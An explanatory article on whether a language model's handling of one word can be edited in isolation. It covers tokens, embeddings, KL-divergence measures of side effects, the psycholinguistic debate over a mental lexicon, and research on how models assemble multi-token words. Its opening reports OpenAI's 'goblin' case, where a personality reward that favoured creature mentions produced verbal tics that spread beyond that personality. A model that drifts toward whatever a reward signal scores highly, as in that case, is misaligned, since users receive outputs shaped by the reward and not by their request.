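# Can a Single Word Be Changed in Isolation Inside a Language Model?

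## Tokens, words and vectors in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every piece of text that could come next. A chatbot writes its answers by using these probabilities to choose one piece after another. People who study or adjust these models often want to change how a model treats one word, for example to make it use the word less or to correct what it associates with a name. The practical question is whether they can do this without changing anything else.

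The history of "goblin" in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) suggests that changing one word in isolation can be hard. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal in training, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward applied only under that personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons became verbal tics too. OpenAI's fixes were also broad. It retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was found, so OpenAI added a written instruction for that model in its coding tool, Codex. None of these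 measures acts on the word itself, and it is not obvious what would count as a word inside a model.

### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes any text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol, and each has its own number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use because its weights are public, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-4's has 100,277, and the newer one for o1 and GPT-5 has 200,019, according to the University of New Mexico. The numbers carry no meaning, so tokens with consecutive numbers, such as 9906 and 9907, need not be related. Anthropic's *Tokens*, a tutorial for users of its models, describes a model as "locked to a tokenizer" because the model learns to use only that tokenizer's numbers.

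Calvin University's student notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* follows the unfinished sentence "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through GPT-2. The tokenizer turns the sentence's nine words and one comma into ten numbers: 14862, 318, 616, 25949, 11, 523, 616, 2802, 318, 607. The numbers 318 ("is") and 616 ("my") each appear twice because those words do.

The model looks up one row of a table, the embedding matrix, for each token number. This row is the token's input vector, and in GPT-2 it has 768 numbers. The model fetches the same row for both copies of 616. GPT-2 then adds a vector that depends only on the position in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains that some other architectures introduce position later, inside the attention step.

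From here on the model holds one vector at each position, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the state at "mother" can draw on the states at "Alice" and "aunt" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as a plain sum:

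h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

This version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, which makes 13 hidden states at each position if one counts the starting one.

To predict the next token, the model rescales the last hidden state at the last position, h, and takes the inner product of the result with every row of a second table, the unembedding matrix, which holds an output vector u_t for each token t. The inner product is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. It gives the token's raw score, or logit.

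z_t = u_t · h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, with the sum running over every token j in the vocabulary:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Softmax gives the same probabilities if the same number is added to every logit, a fact that *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses to simplify its analysis. Raising only the middle logit, from 2 to 3, changes the probabilities to 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The other two tokens lose probability even though their logits haven't changed, because the three probabilities must sum to one.

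GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for input and output, so a token's input and output vectors are identical. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) calls the weights of such a model "tied"; an untied model learns two separate matrices. In a tied model, editing a token's vector to change how the model processes it as input also changes when the model outputs it.

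Only 768 of this GPT-2's 124,439,808 weights (adjustable numbers) belong to any one token, and they make up its row in the table. The whole table holds about 31% of the weights. Nearly all the rest are in the layers, which process every token.

### Words, tokens and occurrences

A model's vocabulary may have several entries for the word "cat": "cat" with nothing before it, " cat" with a leading space (the usual form in the middle of a sentence), "Cat" with a capital, and the plural " cats". Each entry has its own number and its own vectors. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the same word gets a different number after a space than after a quotation mark.

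Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted how many forms of the same word are stored in cl100k, the GPT-4 tokenizer. A word can have six forms: lower case, title case and upper case, each with and without a leading space. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole. These have 4.2 forms on average, and 771 have all six. Each form is trained on its own occurrences, so the rarer form of a common word can get as little training as a rare string. To test whether this harms prediction, Land and Meister trained small models (298 million weights) with a tokenizer that removes the space duplicates. The models predicted English and Russian text slightly better, by 1 to 2% at best, and Korean no better. Some of that gain may come from the new tokenizer's explicit marking of word boundaries, because the experiment did not test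 that change separately from the removal of duplicates.

Training brings the vectors for different forms of a word somewhat closer together. In the Calvin notebook, the tokens whose vectors have the largest inner product with that of " her" are, in order, " her" itself, " hers", " herself", "Her" and " she". But each token still has its own row, so editing only the row for " cat" leaves the row for "Cat", at the start of a sentence, unchanged.

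Many words have no row of their own because the tokenizer splits them into several tokens. In *The difference between tokens and words*, John D. Cook ran an English word list through the same GPT-4 tokenizer and found 6,015 words that take one token, 37,012 that take two and 26,283 that take three. The tokenizer has an entry for " trumpet" but cuts "flugelhorn" into " fl", "ug", "el" and "horn", so neither table has a vector for it. However, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that a model's layers can combine such pieces into a state that works like a vector for the whole word. Land and Meister found 5,178 words that cl100k keeps whole or splits depending on whether a space comes first.

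An occurrence is one appearance of a word at one place in one text. The Alice sentence contains two occurrences of " my", which share a token and an input vector but not a hidden state. Their hidden states differ even before the first layer because GPT-2 has added position vectors, and the lists of tokens closest to the two states are already in a slightly different order. Attention then adds different information to each state, because the first " my" follows only "Alice is", while the second also follows the statement that Alice is an aunt.

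The scope of an intervention depends on whether it changes a token's input vector, a hidden state or a dictionary word. A new input vector for " my" affects every occurrence of that token in every text. Changing one hidden state while the model is running affects that occurrence and whatever comes after it in the same text. Changing the dictionary word would require finding all of its tokens and handling the contexts in which the tokenizer breaks it into pieces.

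Word2vec and similar methods of the early 2010s gave each word one vector, the same in every sentence. Since no further layers changed that vector, the word looked like a natural unit.

### Directions and similarity

Individual entries of a vector rarely mean anything a person could name, so researchers look for directions in the space of vectors along which some property varies, such as kind versus cruel. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one word's vector from another's. In the Calvin notebook, the GPT-2 vector for "he" is subtracted from the one for "she", and the difference is added to the vector for "his". The token with the largest inner product with the result is " her". Similarly, subtracting "big" from "biggest" and adding "small" gives " smallest".

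Directions that represent a change in meaning, such as from "man" to "woman", seem real but approximate. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried the best-known example, king − man + woman, on the input vectors of a modern language model. "Queen" was not the nearest token to the result, even after he left out tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women", though "queen" and "girl" were both among the 40 nearest.

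The inner product has a drawback as a measure of closeness, which is that it grows with the length of the vectors, so a long vector can score highly against tokens it has little to do with. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In many of the models that Guha examined, most pairs of tokens have a similarity close to 0, but some, such as "cat" and "Cat", have higher values. He separates incidental from meaningful similarity with a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean, which he calls a heuristic. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, the threshold is 0.0645.

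Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens but vectors of only 4,096 numbers, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Some incidental similarity between unrelated tokens is therefore unavoidable, and pushing the hidden state along one token's output vector will also change other tokens' logits. Guha also found a second group of models, mostly with shorter vectors and tied weights, in which the input vectors are not close to perpendicular. The average similarity between two tokens in that group is typically between 0.1 and 0.9.

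### Measuring what else has changed

The usual way to change a trained model is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of new examples and shifts some or all of the existing weights. Since most weights are used for every word, fine-tuning can also change how the model handles text very different from the examples. The alternative is to freeze the model, which means keeping its existing weights fixed and training only newly added ones. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with single words, adding new tokens to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and training only the new input vectors. The model can take a new token as input but cannot produce it, because its predictions still cover only the old vocabulary.

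Either way, someone has to check what else moved. Looking at the model's first choice of next token is not enough, since the first choice may survive while the probabilities beneath it shift. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original model's set of probabilities and q the altered model's, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_t ln(p_t / q_t)

This quantity is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the altered model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Raising the middle logit in the three-token example above gives a value of 0.11.

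Some of that 0.11 is the intended change. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) separates it from the rest by leaving out the target token, rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and computing the divergence again. In the example the result is 0, because the other two tokens are still in a ratio of about 20 to 1. Real edits also affect unrelated predictions. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 factual edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, another open Meta model, and measured the drift on unrelated prompts. The average KL divergence on the prompt text was 2.48 after an existing fine-tuning method and 0.135 after their own method, which penalises drift during training. With natural logarithms, the first figure means that the tokens the original model expected had become about 12 times less likely, on a geometric average. The second corresponds to a factor of about 1.14.

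KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping p and q in the three-token example gives 0.12 instead of 0.11. The choice of test prompts matters more. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) measures off-target (unintended) change as the average KL divergence over a chosen set of prompts. It also has a stricter rule, which requires the divergence on every prompt to stay below a tolerance. The stricter rule helps because an average over hundreds of prompts can hide large unintended changes on a few of them. Neither rule covers prompts outside the set, so if the set has no sentences about kittens, a low score after an edit to " cat" doesn't show whether " kitten" has changed too.

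## What it would mean for a word to be a separate unit

If an edit to " cat" also changes what a model does with " kitten", someone has to decide whether that is a fault in the edit or a proper part of it. The decision depends on what it would mean for " cat" to be a separate thing in the first place. Four conditions matter:

- Located: an identifiable part of the model carries the word.
- Separable: that part can change while other words stay as they were.
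- Self-sufficient: the part holds the word's meaning without help from the context or from other weights.
- Portable: the part still works after someone moves it elsewhere, for example into another model.

Each of these can hold without the others, so establishing one does not establish the rest. Suppose researchers traced a model's knowledge that olives grow on trees to a few weights in one layer, and then found that the model uses the same weights for figs. They would have located the knowledge, but they couldn't change it for olives alone. The weights would also do nothing without the layers around them, and copying them into another model would be useless.

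Training could make a word separable even if nobody could point to the part of the model that carries it. Small adjustments to millions of weights, trained with a penalty on any other change in behavior, might alter how a model treats "olive" and leave every other word as it was. The adjustments would work only with the original weights, so they would be neither self-sufficient nor portable.

A word's spelling is portable, but it has none of the other properties of a separate unit. Anyone can type "olive" into any model trained on English and it will work, but only because that model has already learned the word. The five letters aren't part of the model and contain no information about olives.

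A model's complete set of weights is self-sufficient, since it includes everything the model uses to process "olive". But the model also uses these weights for every other word, so changing them freely would change all those words too, and putting them into another model would mean replacing that model.

### The argument from the lookup table

The case for treating a word as a separate unit usually starts from the input vector:

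1. Each token has its own input vector.
2. Changing that vector cannot affect how the model processes text that does not contain the token.
3. How the model treats the word depends on the vector.
4. So it is possible to change the word's meaning alone.

Researchers rarely spell out the argument, but they often write as if its conclusion were obvious. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), for example, defines a token's embedding as a vector that "captures the semantics of the token". This shorthand is reasonable in a paper about something else, and becomes a problem only when someone relies on it to predict the effects of an edit.

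Step 1 is true of tokens, though a common word may have as many as six tokens and a rare word may have none of its own. Step 2 follows from the arithmetic if the model is untied, because the model uses a token's row only when that token appears in the text. Step 2 is false in a tied model such as GPT-2, because the same row also scores the token as a possible next word at every position. Even in an untied model, step 2 doesn't cover text that contains the token. In "The cat ignored the dog", a new vector for " cat" can also change the hidden state at " dog" through attention.

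Step 3 is also true, but the inference from step 3 to step 4 is weak. The model's layers may hold most of what it has learned about a word, with the word's input vector determining which part of that information is used. Changing the vector would then change which information the model uses without changing the information itself.

*A computational cognitive neuroscience perspective on word meaning in context* (McClelland, 2018) takes a similar view of human word knowledge. People who follow baseball know that players hit the ball with a bat, that the bat can break if the ball strikes it too near the handle, and that bats come in different sizes for different players. McClelland calls patterns of brain activity like the one that represents the bat "the entry point into a large body of articulate knowledge", and he does not place all of these facts in the pattern itself.

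An older experiment appears to directly support the address view. Elman (1995), in *Language as a dynamical system*, trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences made from 29 nouns and verbs. The network received each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 in a randomly assigned place, so nothing in the input made "cat" more like "dog" than like "sandwich". After training, Elman averaged the network's hidden states for each word over all its contexts and grouped the averages by similarity. Verbs separated from nouns, and among the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones and edible things from breakable ones.

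However, a list of zeros with a single one corresponds to a token's number in a modern model, not to its input vector. The network multiplies the list by a table of trained weights. This selects the weights for that one position, which serve as the word's input vector. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) describe word2vec's vectors the same way in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. So Elman's result shows that the categories were not in the label, but it doesn't show how much of the structure was in each word's own weights and how much was in the weights that all the words shared.

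Input vectors in real models seem to fall somewhere between arbitrary labels and full definitions. GPT-2's vector for " her" is close to the vectors for related words, so it carries information about what sort of word " her" is. But if someone kept all the input vectors and replaced the weights in the layers with random numbers, the model would no longer do anything sensible with " her".

A weaker version of step 4 holds. Changing a token's vector can make the model treat the token as something its layers can already interpret, and training new words in frozen models relies on this. It is much less clear whether a new vector can give a token a meaning the layers have never had to handle.

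### Exchanging "cat" and "dog"

If someone exchanges the vectors of the tokens " cat" and " dog" in an untied model, the result depends on which vectors they exchange.

| Vectors exchanged | How the model reads " dog" | What it writes where it would have written " cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | as " cat" | " dog" |
| Input only | as " cat" | " cat" |
| Output only | as " dog" | " dog" |

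Exchanging both pairs only renames the tokens. Let s be the operation that swaps " cat" and " dog" wherever they occur in a text. If p gives the original model's probabilities and q the altered model's, then for every text x and every token t

q(s(t) | s(x)) = p(t | x)

The altered model treats "The dog purred" exactly as the original treated "The cat purred". The layers still do everything they did with cats, but under the label "dog". On ordinary text the KL divergence between the two models could be large, although swapping the labels back would reduce it to zero. In a tied model this is the only possible swap.

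Exchanging only the input vectors has odder effects. The model now processes "The dog slept" as if it were about a cat. Its output vectors are unchanged, so if it mentions the animal again it will probably write " cat", and it will then process that token as " dog". The prompt "A kitten grows up to be a" contains neither token, so the probabilities for the next word do not change, as step 2 implies. If the model then writes " cat", the exchange affects its predictions from the following token onward.

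These exchanges leave " cats" unchanged, so it still means cats. With the input vectors swapped, the model treats "one dog and two cats" as three cats. Exchanging every form of both words would still leave " kitten" unchanged, and with both pairs exchanged, the model's output would describe a kitten as growing up to be a dog.

The thought experiment can't show whether an input vector is an address or holds the word's whole meaning, because swapping two addresses would have the same effect as swapping two complete definitions. A better test is to change the layers and leave the vector alone. If the model then treats the word differently, the vector did not hold the whole meaning. Fine-tuning the layers can have this effect.

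### Meaning as relations to other words

The opposite argument starts from the leftover link between " kitten" and " cat". On this view, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Any change to one word therefore changes those relations, and so also changes the meanings of the words it is related to.

Grindrod and colleagues cite the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's example that English "sheep" differs in value from French "mouton" partly because English also has "mutton" for the meat. If English lost "mutton", "sheep" might have to cover the meat as well, although nobody had set out to change that word. Philosophers mostly use the idea that changing one word changes others as an objection to relational theories. If every change in a vocabulary altered every meaning, two people who knew slightly different words could never mean the same thing.

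The simplest relational model just counts how often words occur near each other. In a toy example from Grindrod and colleagues, the counts are:

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

The rows, treated as vectors, have a cosine similarity of 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". Suppose that cats bark as often as dogs in the texts, so that the 4 becomes 77. The similarity of "dog" and "cat" rises to almost 1 and that of "cat" and "bird" to 0.20, while that of "dog" and "bird" stays at 0.21. "Dog" has lost most of what distinguished it from "cat", although its own row has not changed.

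The argument is right that other words' relations change, but wrong that they all do. Changing one word's vector in a vocabulary of N words alters at most N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairwise similarities, or 2/N of them. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, that is about 0.004%, and every other token keeps all of its relations except possibly the one with the edited token. If a word's vector is perpendicular to both the old and the new vector of the edited word, their similarity stays at zero, while for close neighbours of either vector it may change a lot.

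Adding new text is a harder test of the same reply, because it can move many words at once. Grindrod and colleagues built a count model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long, and added a Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words. Stein uses "glass" twice and Hemingway five times. The nearest neighbours of "glass" were "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" before the addition, and "saucer", "waiter" and "table" after it. "Know" occurs 1,405 times in Stein and 3 times in Hemingway. All of its similarity scores moved slightly (its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284), but its nine nearest neighbours and their order stayed the same.

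A larger trial with word2vec had similar results. Adding 21 million words from a philosophy encyclopedia to 143 million words of Wikipedia changed the neighbours of "atomism", which is rare in Wikipedia, but only swapped two places in the top ten for "can". These are a few illustrative words, and word2vec gives somewhat different vectors each time it runs. Still, the results count against the claim that any change alters everything, and they suggest that rare words are the easiest to disturb.

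The reply relies on measuring meaning by relations rather than coordinates. Grindrod and colleagues point out that rotating all the vectors together about the origin changes their individual numbers but preserves every similarity between them. This affects two of the four conditions. A vector that is well placed in its own model may not be portable, since another model may have learned much the same arrangement in a rotated form, where the same numbers point to unrelated words. And "other words stay as they were" can mean that their numbers stay the same or that their relations do. Editing the input vector of " cat" leaves the numbers for " kitten" alone but may change how close the two are.

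### Damage and entailed change

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model treat olives as metal objects. If the model still recommends olives in a salad, the edit has not worked. A perfectly isolated edit would have this result, because it would change the answer to "What are olives made of?" and no other prediction.

A successful edit should therefore change some other predictions too. An entailed change is one that a person who accepted the new meaning would also make, such as no longer calling olives edible. Damage is a change that the new meaning gives no reason for, such as describing figs as metal or no longer being able to say what colour olive green is.

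The line between the two is not always sharp. Someone who learns that olives are metal has to give up either the belief that people eat olives or the belief that people don't eat metal, and the new fact alone doesn't determine which. Grindrod and colleagues mention a related idea from the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, that predictions follow from a whole theory and not from its individual statements. Whoever makes the edit has to choose which old beliefs to keep, preferably before measuring the results.

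This complicates the use of KL divergence as a measure of side effects. After the olive edit, the value should be low on prompts about figs, but a value near zero on prompts about eating olives would suggest that the edit had failed. A fair test needs one set of prompts on which the model should not change and another on which it should, with the expected answers written down for the second set.

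How much an intervention needs to change depends on its purpose. OpenAI wanted its models to mention goblins less often, which is no reason to change what they say about goblins when a user asks. For that kind of goal, the ideal is to change the word in isolation, except that other words must gain whatever probability " goblin" loses.

### The dispute over the mental lexicon

Psychologists and linguists have long disagreed about a similar question in people, whether the mind contains a lexicon, a store with an entry for each word. Elman (2009), in *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones*, uses the linguist Ray Jackendoff's statement of the standard view, in which an entry lists a little information about a word's sound, grammar and meaning. On this view, words are like bricks and grammatical rules are the mortar that holds them together. The symbol for a word is the same wherever it occurs.

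Elman did not deny that people know a great deal about individual words, but he rejected the idea that this knowledge sits in a list of entries. Elman (2004), in *An alternative view of the mental lexicon*, proposed that words are stimuli that act directly on mental states, and that a word's properties show in its effects on those states. The bones in the title of the 2009 paper come from the psychologist David Rumelhart, who compared words to bone fragments and the listener to a palaeontologist who combines them with background knowledge to reconstruct the whole animal.

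His evidence came mostly from experiments on what readers expect to come next. The verb "cut" raises different expectations after "surgeon" than after "lumberjack". In one study, people read sentences such as "The journalist checked the spelling of his latest report", or the same sentence with "mechanic" in place of "journalist". They slowed down after the unexpected combination, and recordings of their brain activity showed a response to the mismatch at the word "spelling". In another, readers took longer over "wood" when the sentence described Susan cutting it with scissors rather than a saw. The form of the verb also matters, since "was skating" made people quicker to say "arena" but "had skated" did not.

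Context can also override such expectations. Readers normally expect a shopper to save money and a lifeguard to save people, but a preceding story about a disaster or a sale can change that.

Elman saw three options for a theory of the lexicon. The lexicon could include only what is systematic across classes of verbs, but he doubted that anyone could draw that boundary. It could include everything relevant to how people use and interpret a word, but the relevant contexts may be unlimited, and the entries would duplicate much of a person's knowledge of the world. Elman chose the third option, in which the lexicon includes none of this information. The speed of the effects mattered to his case, because they would be delayed if people looked up a word first and consulted their general knowledge only later.

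The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Three of the studies, including those on the journalist and the scissors, were unpublished when Elman cited them. He also conceded that a lexicon might account for the results if it could interact immediately with other kinds of knowledge, and that it wasn't obvious how to test between the two theories. His main argument for his own view was that it would lead researchers to look for interactions they would be less likely to look for if they thought of the lexicon as a dictionary.

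McClelland agrees that the brain builds a new representation of a word each time, and thinks the underlying knowledge lies in the connections between neurons throughout the language system. Part of his evidence is semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose knowledge of words and objects together. On a test of whether a pyramid goes with a palm tree or a pine, patients do about equally badly with pictures and printed words. Damage to a store that held only words would not obviously impair their performance with pictures too.

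Shared connections make it hard to change one item alone. McClelland describes a simulated network that had learned about typical birds and fish before researchers taught it about penguins, which share properties with both. When they taught it quickly by repeating the facts about penguins, they damaged what it had learned about the other animals. The remedy is to mix the new examples with old ones and teach them slowly.

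On McClelland's account, the brain also has a faster route, which stores new experiences in the medial temporal lobes while the rest of the system learns them more slowly. After surgeons removed this region from the patient Henry Molaison, he kept his old vocabulary but was profoundly unable to learn new words in the laboratory. So even if word knowledge ends up spread across shared connections, a new word may at first be stored partly separately from other words.

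Elman reports an exchange that comes close to describing a modern language model. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that a word must contribute roughly the same meaning to every expression it occurs in. McClelland and two colleagues answered that a word "exerts the same force on the representation at each occurrence", but that this force combines with others from the context. A language model likewise uses the same input vector for a token every time, and the vector's effect depends on the hidden states and weights it interacts with. The embedding matrix is therefore a kind of lexicon, though its entries are far from complete.

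Defenders of the lexicon point out that some limits on interpretation belong to particular words. Hogeweg and Vicente (2020), in *On the nature of the lexicon*, discuss the German phrase "schnelle Pilzsuppe", quick mushroom soup, which can mean soup that someone made in a short time. But "flinke Pilzsuppe", nimble mushroom soup, can't mean soup that someone made nimbly. Knowledge about soup is the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the adjectives. The example shows that people know something specific about each word, which Elman accepted, but it doesn't show that they keep this knowledge in a separate store.

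Other researchers keep the idea of a lexicon but drop the comparison with a printed dictionary. *From Lexicon to Flexicon* cites the psycholinguist Gary Libben's argument that treating the lexicon as static has made it harder to model how a person's vocabulary changes over time, especially in bilinguals. *Probabilistic modeling of the semantic fluency task with extended Markov networks* likewise treats the lexicon as a dynamic system of word forms, meanings and the links between them.

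Hogeweg and Vicente doubt that the evidence can yet decide how much a lexical entry contains. Rich entries duplicate general knowledge, while it is unclear what thin entries contribute. The two views may also turn out to be indistinguishable. This makes it uncertain what the olive edit changes. On a rich view, "people eat olives" is part of what "olive" means, so removing it changes the word, whereas on a thin view the word stays the same and the model has a new belief about olives.

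## Words that the model assembles from several tokens

In Kaplan and colleagues' running example, a tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". As with "flugelhorn", the embedding matrix has vectors only for the pieces. Thousands of words could contain "h", and "appiness" is not a word, so the layers have to build the meaning of "unhappiness", a process researchers call detokenization.

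Kaplan and colleagues describe two stages. In the first few layers, attention carries information about "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness". Attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so the last piece is the first place where the whole word is available. The feed-forward networks in the following layers then add a vector for the whole word to the hidden state there. If this is right, the layers hold a second vocabulary, larger than the tokenizer's, which Kaplan and colleagues call an inner lexicon. There is strong evidence that models form whole-word states, but it is less clear that these states come from a store with something like an entry for each word.

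### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether a model's hidden states differ between words and meaningless strings. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among the words. Each token kept a position that it has in real words, so "ing" still came last. They ran both sets through Llama 2 7B. At each of its 32 layers, a simple classifier labelled the last token's hidden state as word or nonword by comparing it with the four nearest states in a labelled set. Its accuracy was little better than chance (50%) in the first layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13.

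The test was repeated on the second-to-last token of words with at least three pieces, to check whether the classifier had only picked up on common sequences of tokens. Those early pieces also go together more often in real words than in shuffled ones, but accuracy was only 61%, so most of the difference appears once the word is complete. The classifier labelled "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word. The real words it got wrong were often rare and complex.

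### Reading a word from one hidden state

The classifier doesn't show that the state identifies which word the model has just processed. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adapting the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens normally compares the state with every token's output vector to show which next token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the current word, so they compared the state with the input vectors instead.

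One way to test whether a model assembles words from several tokens is to take words that are single tokens, and so have their own input vectors, and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The test is whether the input vector closest to the model's state at "ts" is the one for "cats". In Llama 2 7B, the closest vector was the correct one for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. When the words instead contained a typo (a letter swapped, deleted or added), the model still recovered the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

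Words like "unhappiness" have no vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used the method introduced in *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). The researcher runs the model on one text, copies a hidden state, pastes it over a state in a second prompt, and lets the model continue. The researcher writes the second prompt to elicit whatever they want to know. The logit lens is a special case in which the state goes straight to the last layer.

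Kaplan and colleagues prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word in the prompt with the state from its last token in the original text. Nothing else from that text reached the prompt, so the model could write "unhappiness" only if the state at "appiness" was enough to identify it. With states from the best layers, between 5 and 7, Llama 2 7B wrote the correct word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it never did so with a state from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon may not include these words.

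Success in this test does not show that the pasted vector contains all the information about the word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the patch can add information that the vector did not contain. The vector may only identify the word, with the later layers supplying its spelling and everything else.

The model's learned associations can also distort the answer. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a text that described broccoli as purple, then pasted the state for "broccoli" into a question about its colour. The models still tended to answer "green". Across their tests, strong associations of this kind reduced the share of faithful answers by 18.84% on average. A similar effect could inflate the 64%, since the model may be able to complete a common word from a faint trace of it.

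Failures are also ambiguous, because the information may be spread over several positions. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this on names of people, places and organisations. Instead of a written request, they used a single trained vector to prompt the model to write out a name from the state at the name's last token. The best models, with 2.7 to 7 billion weights, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reached 93% when it could also copy from the original text. They conclude that the last token's state does not in general hold the whole name. Averaging the states of all the name's tokens worked better.

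In a control with random three-token sequences, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them from the last state. So the models process names differently from random sequences, rather than simply keeping a record of the preceding tokens. How often a name occurred in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it had. The 65% comes from strict scoring, which treated "New York City" for "NYC" as a failure.

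### How the layers build the word

Kaplan and colleagues found the first stage of the process by measuring attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended to the first far more than a single-token word attended to the word before it. In later layers, attention between the two tokens fell by up to about 90%.

To test the second stage, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They used the logit lens to find the feed-forward updates at "ing" that matched the vector for "eating", and deleted those updates. This removed about 5% of the updates, or one or two layers' worth for each word. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect. Part of this drop is expected, because deleting updates that point towards a word's vector should make the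 state point towards it less.

A second version of the experiment avoids that problem by measuring what the model does with the word. Kaplan and colleagues took countries whose names are single tokens, split each name in two, and asked the model for the country's capital.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Name left whole | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random updates deleted | 74% |
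| Split, updates carrying the name deleted | 41% |

Deleting the updates that carried the name lowered accuracy by 47 points, of which 14 could be due to deleting any updates at all. The remaining 33 points are good evidence that the model uses the assembled word. But the model still gave the right capital 41% of the time, so either some of the word survived the deletion or the model could find the answer without it.

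Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network more precisely. They also split single-token words, and measured success by how similar the last piece's state near the end of the model was to the unsplit word's state. In Llama 2 7B, "fo" + "lder" comes close to "folder" (a cosine similarity of 0.94), but "fo" + "od" does not come close to "food" (0.51). The model also succeeds with "po" + "or" but fails with "err" + "or".

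"Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so any difference between them must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter copied the output of attention in one early layer from the successful run into the failed one, they closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. "Folder" and "food" begin with the same piece, and for that pair copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. The signal is weak and points only slightly towards the vector for the whole word.

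The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families. Models with rotary position encoding, which applies position information during attention, needed one to five layers. Models that add a learned position vector at the start, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten.

Researchers still disagree about whether the feed-forward network looks the word up or computes it. Kaplan and colleagues describe retrieval from a store. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the network's output by various factors and found that the quality of the assembled word changed smoothly, with no threshold, which they take to rule out a discrete lookup. This test seems weak because it scales a vector that the network has already produced, and half of a looked-up vector would also move the hidden state only part of the way. Kaplan and colleagues' lexicon also differs from a dictionary in that they allow several vectors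 to combine to form one word.

How well the model assembles a word depends heavily on where the word is split. Busigin and Pinter found that "ad" + "vanced" led Llama 2 7B to nearly the same predictions as the intact word, with a KL divergence of 0.05. The more natural-looking "advance" + "d" led it to predict "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". All their examples are words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so it remains open whether the same mechanism handles words that the tokenizer always splits, such as "flugelhorn".

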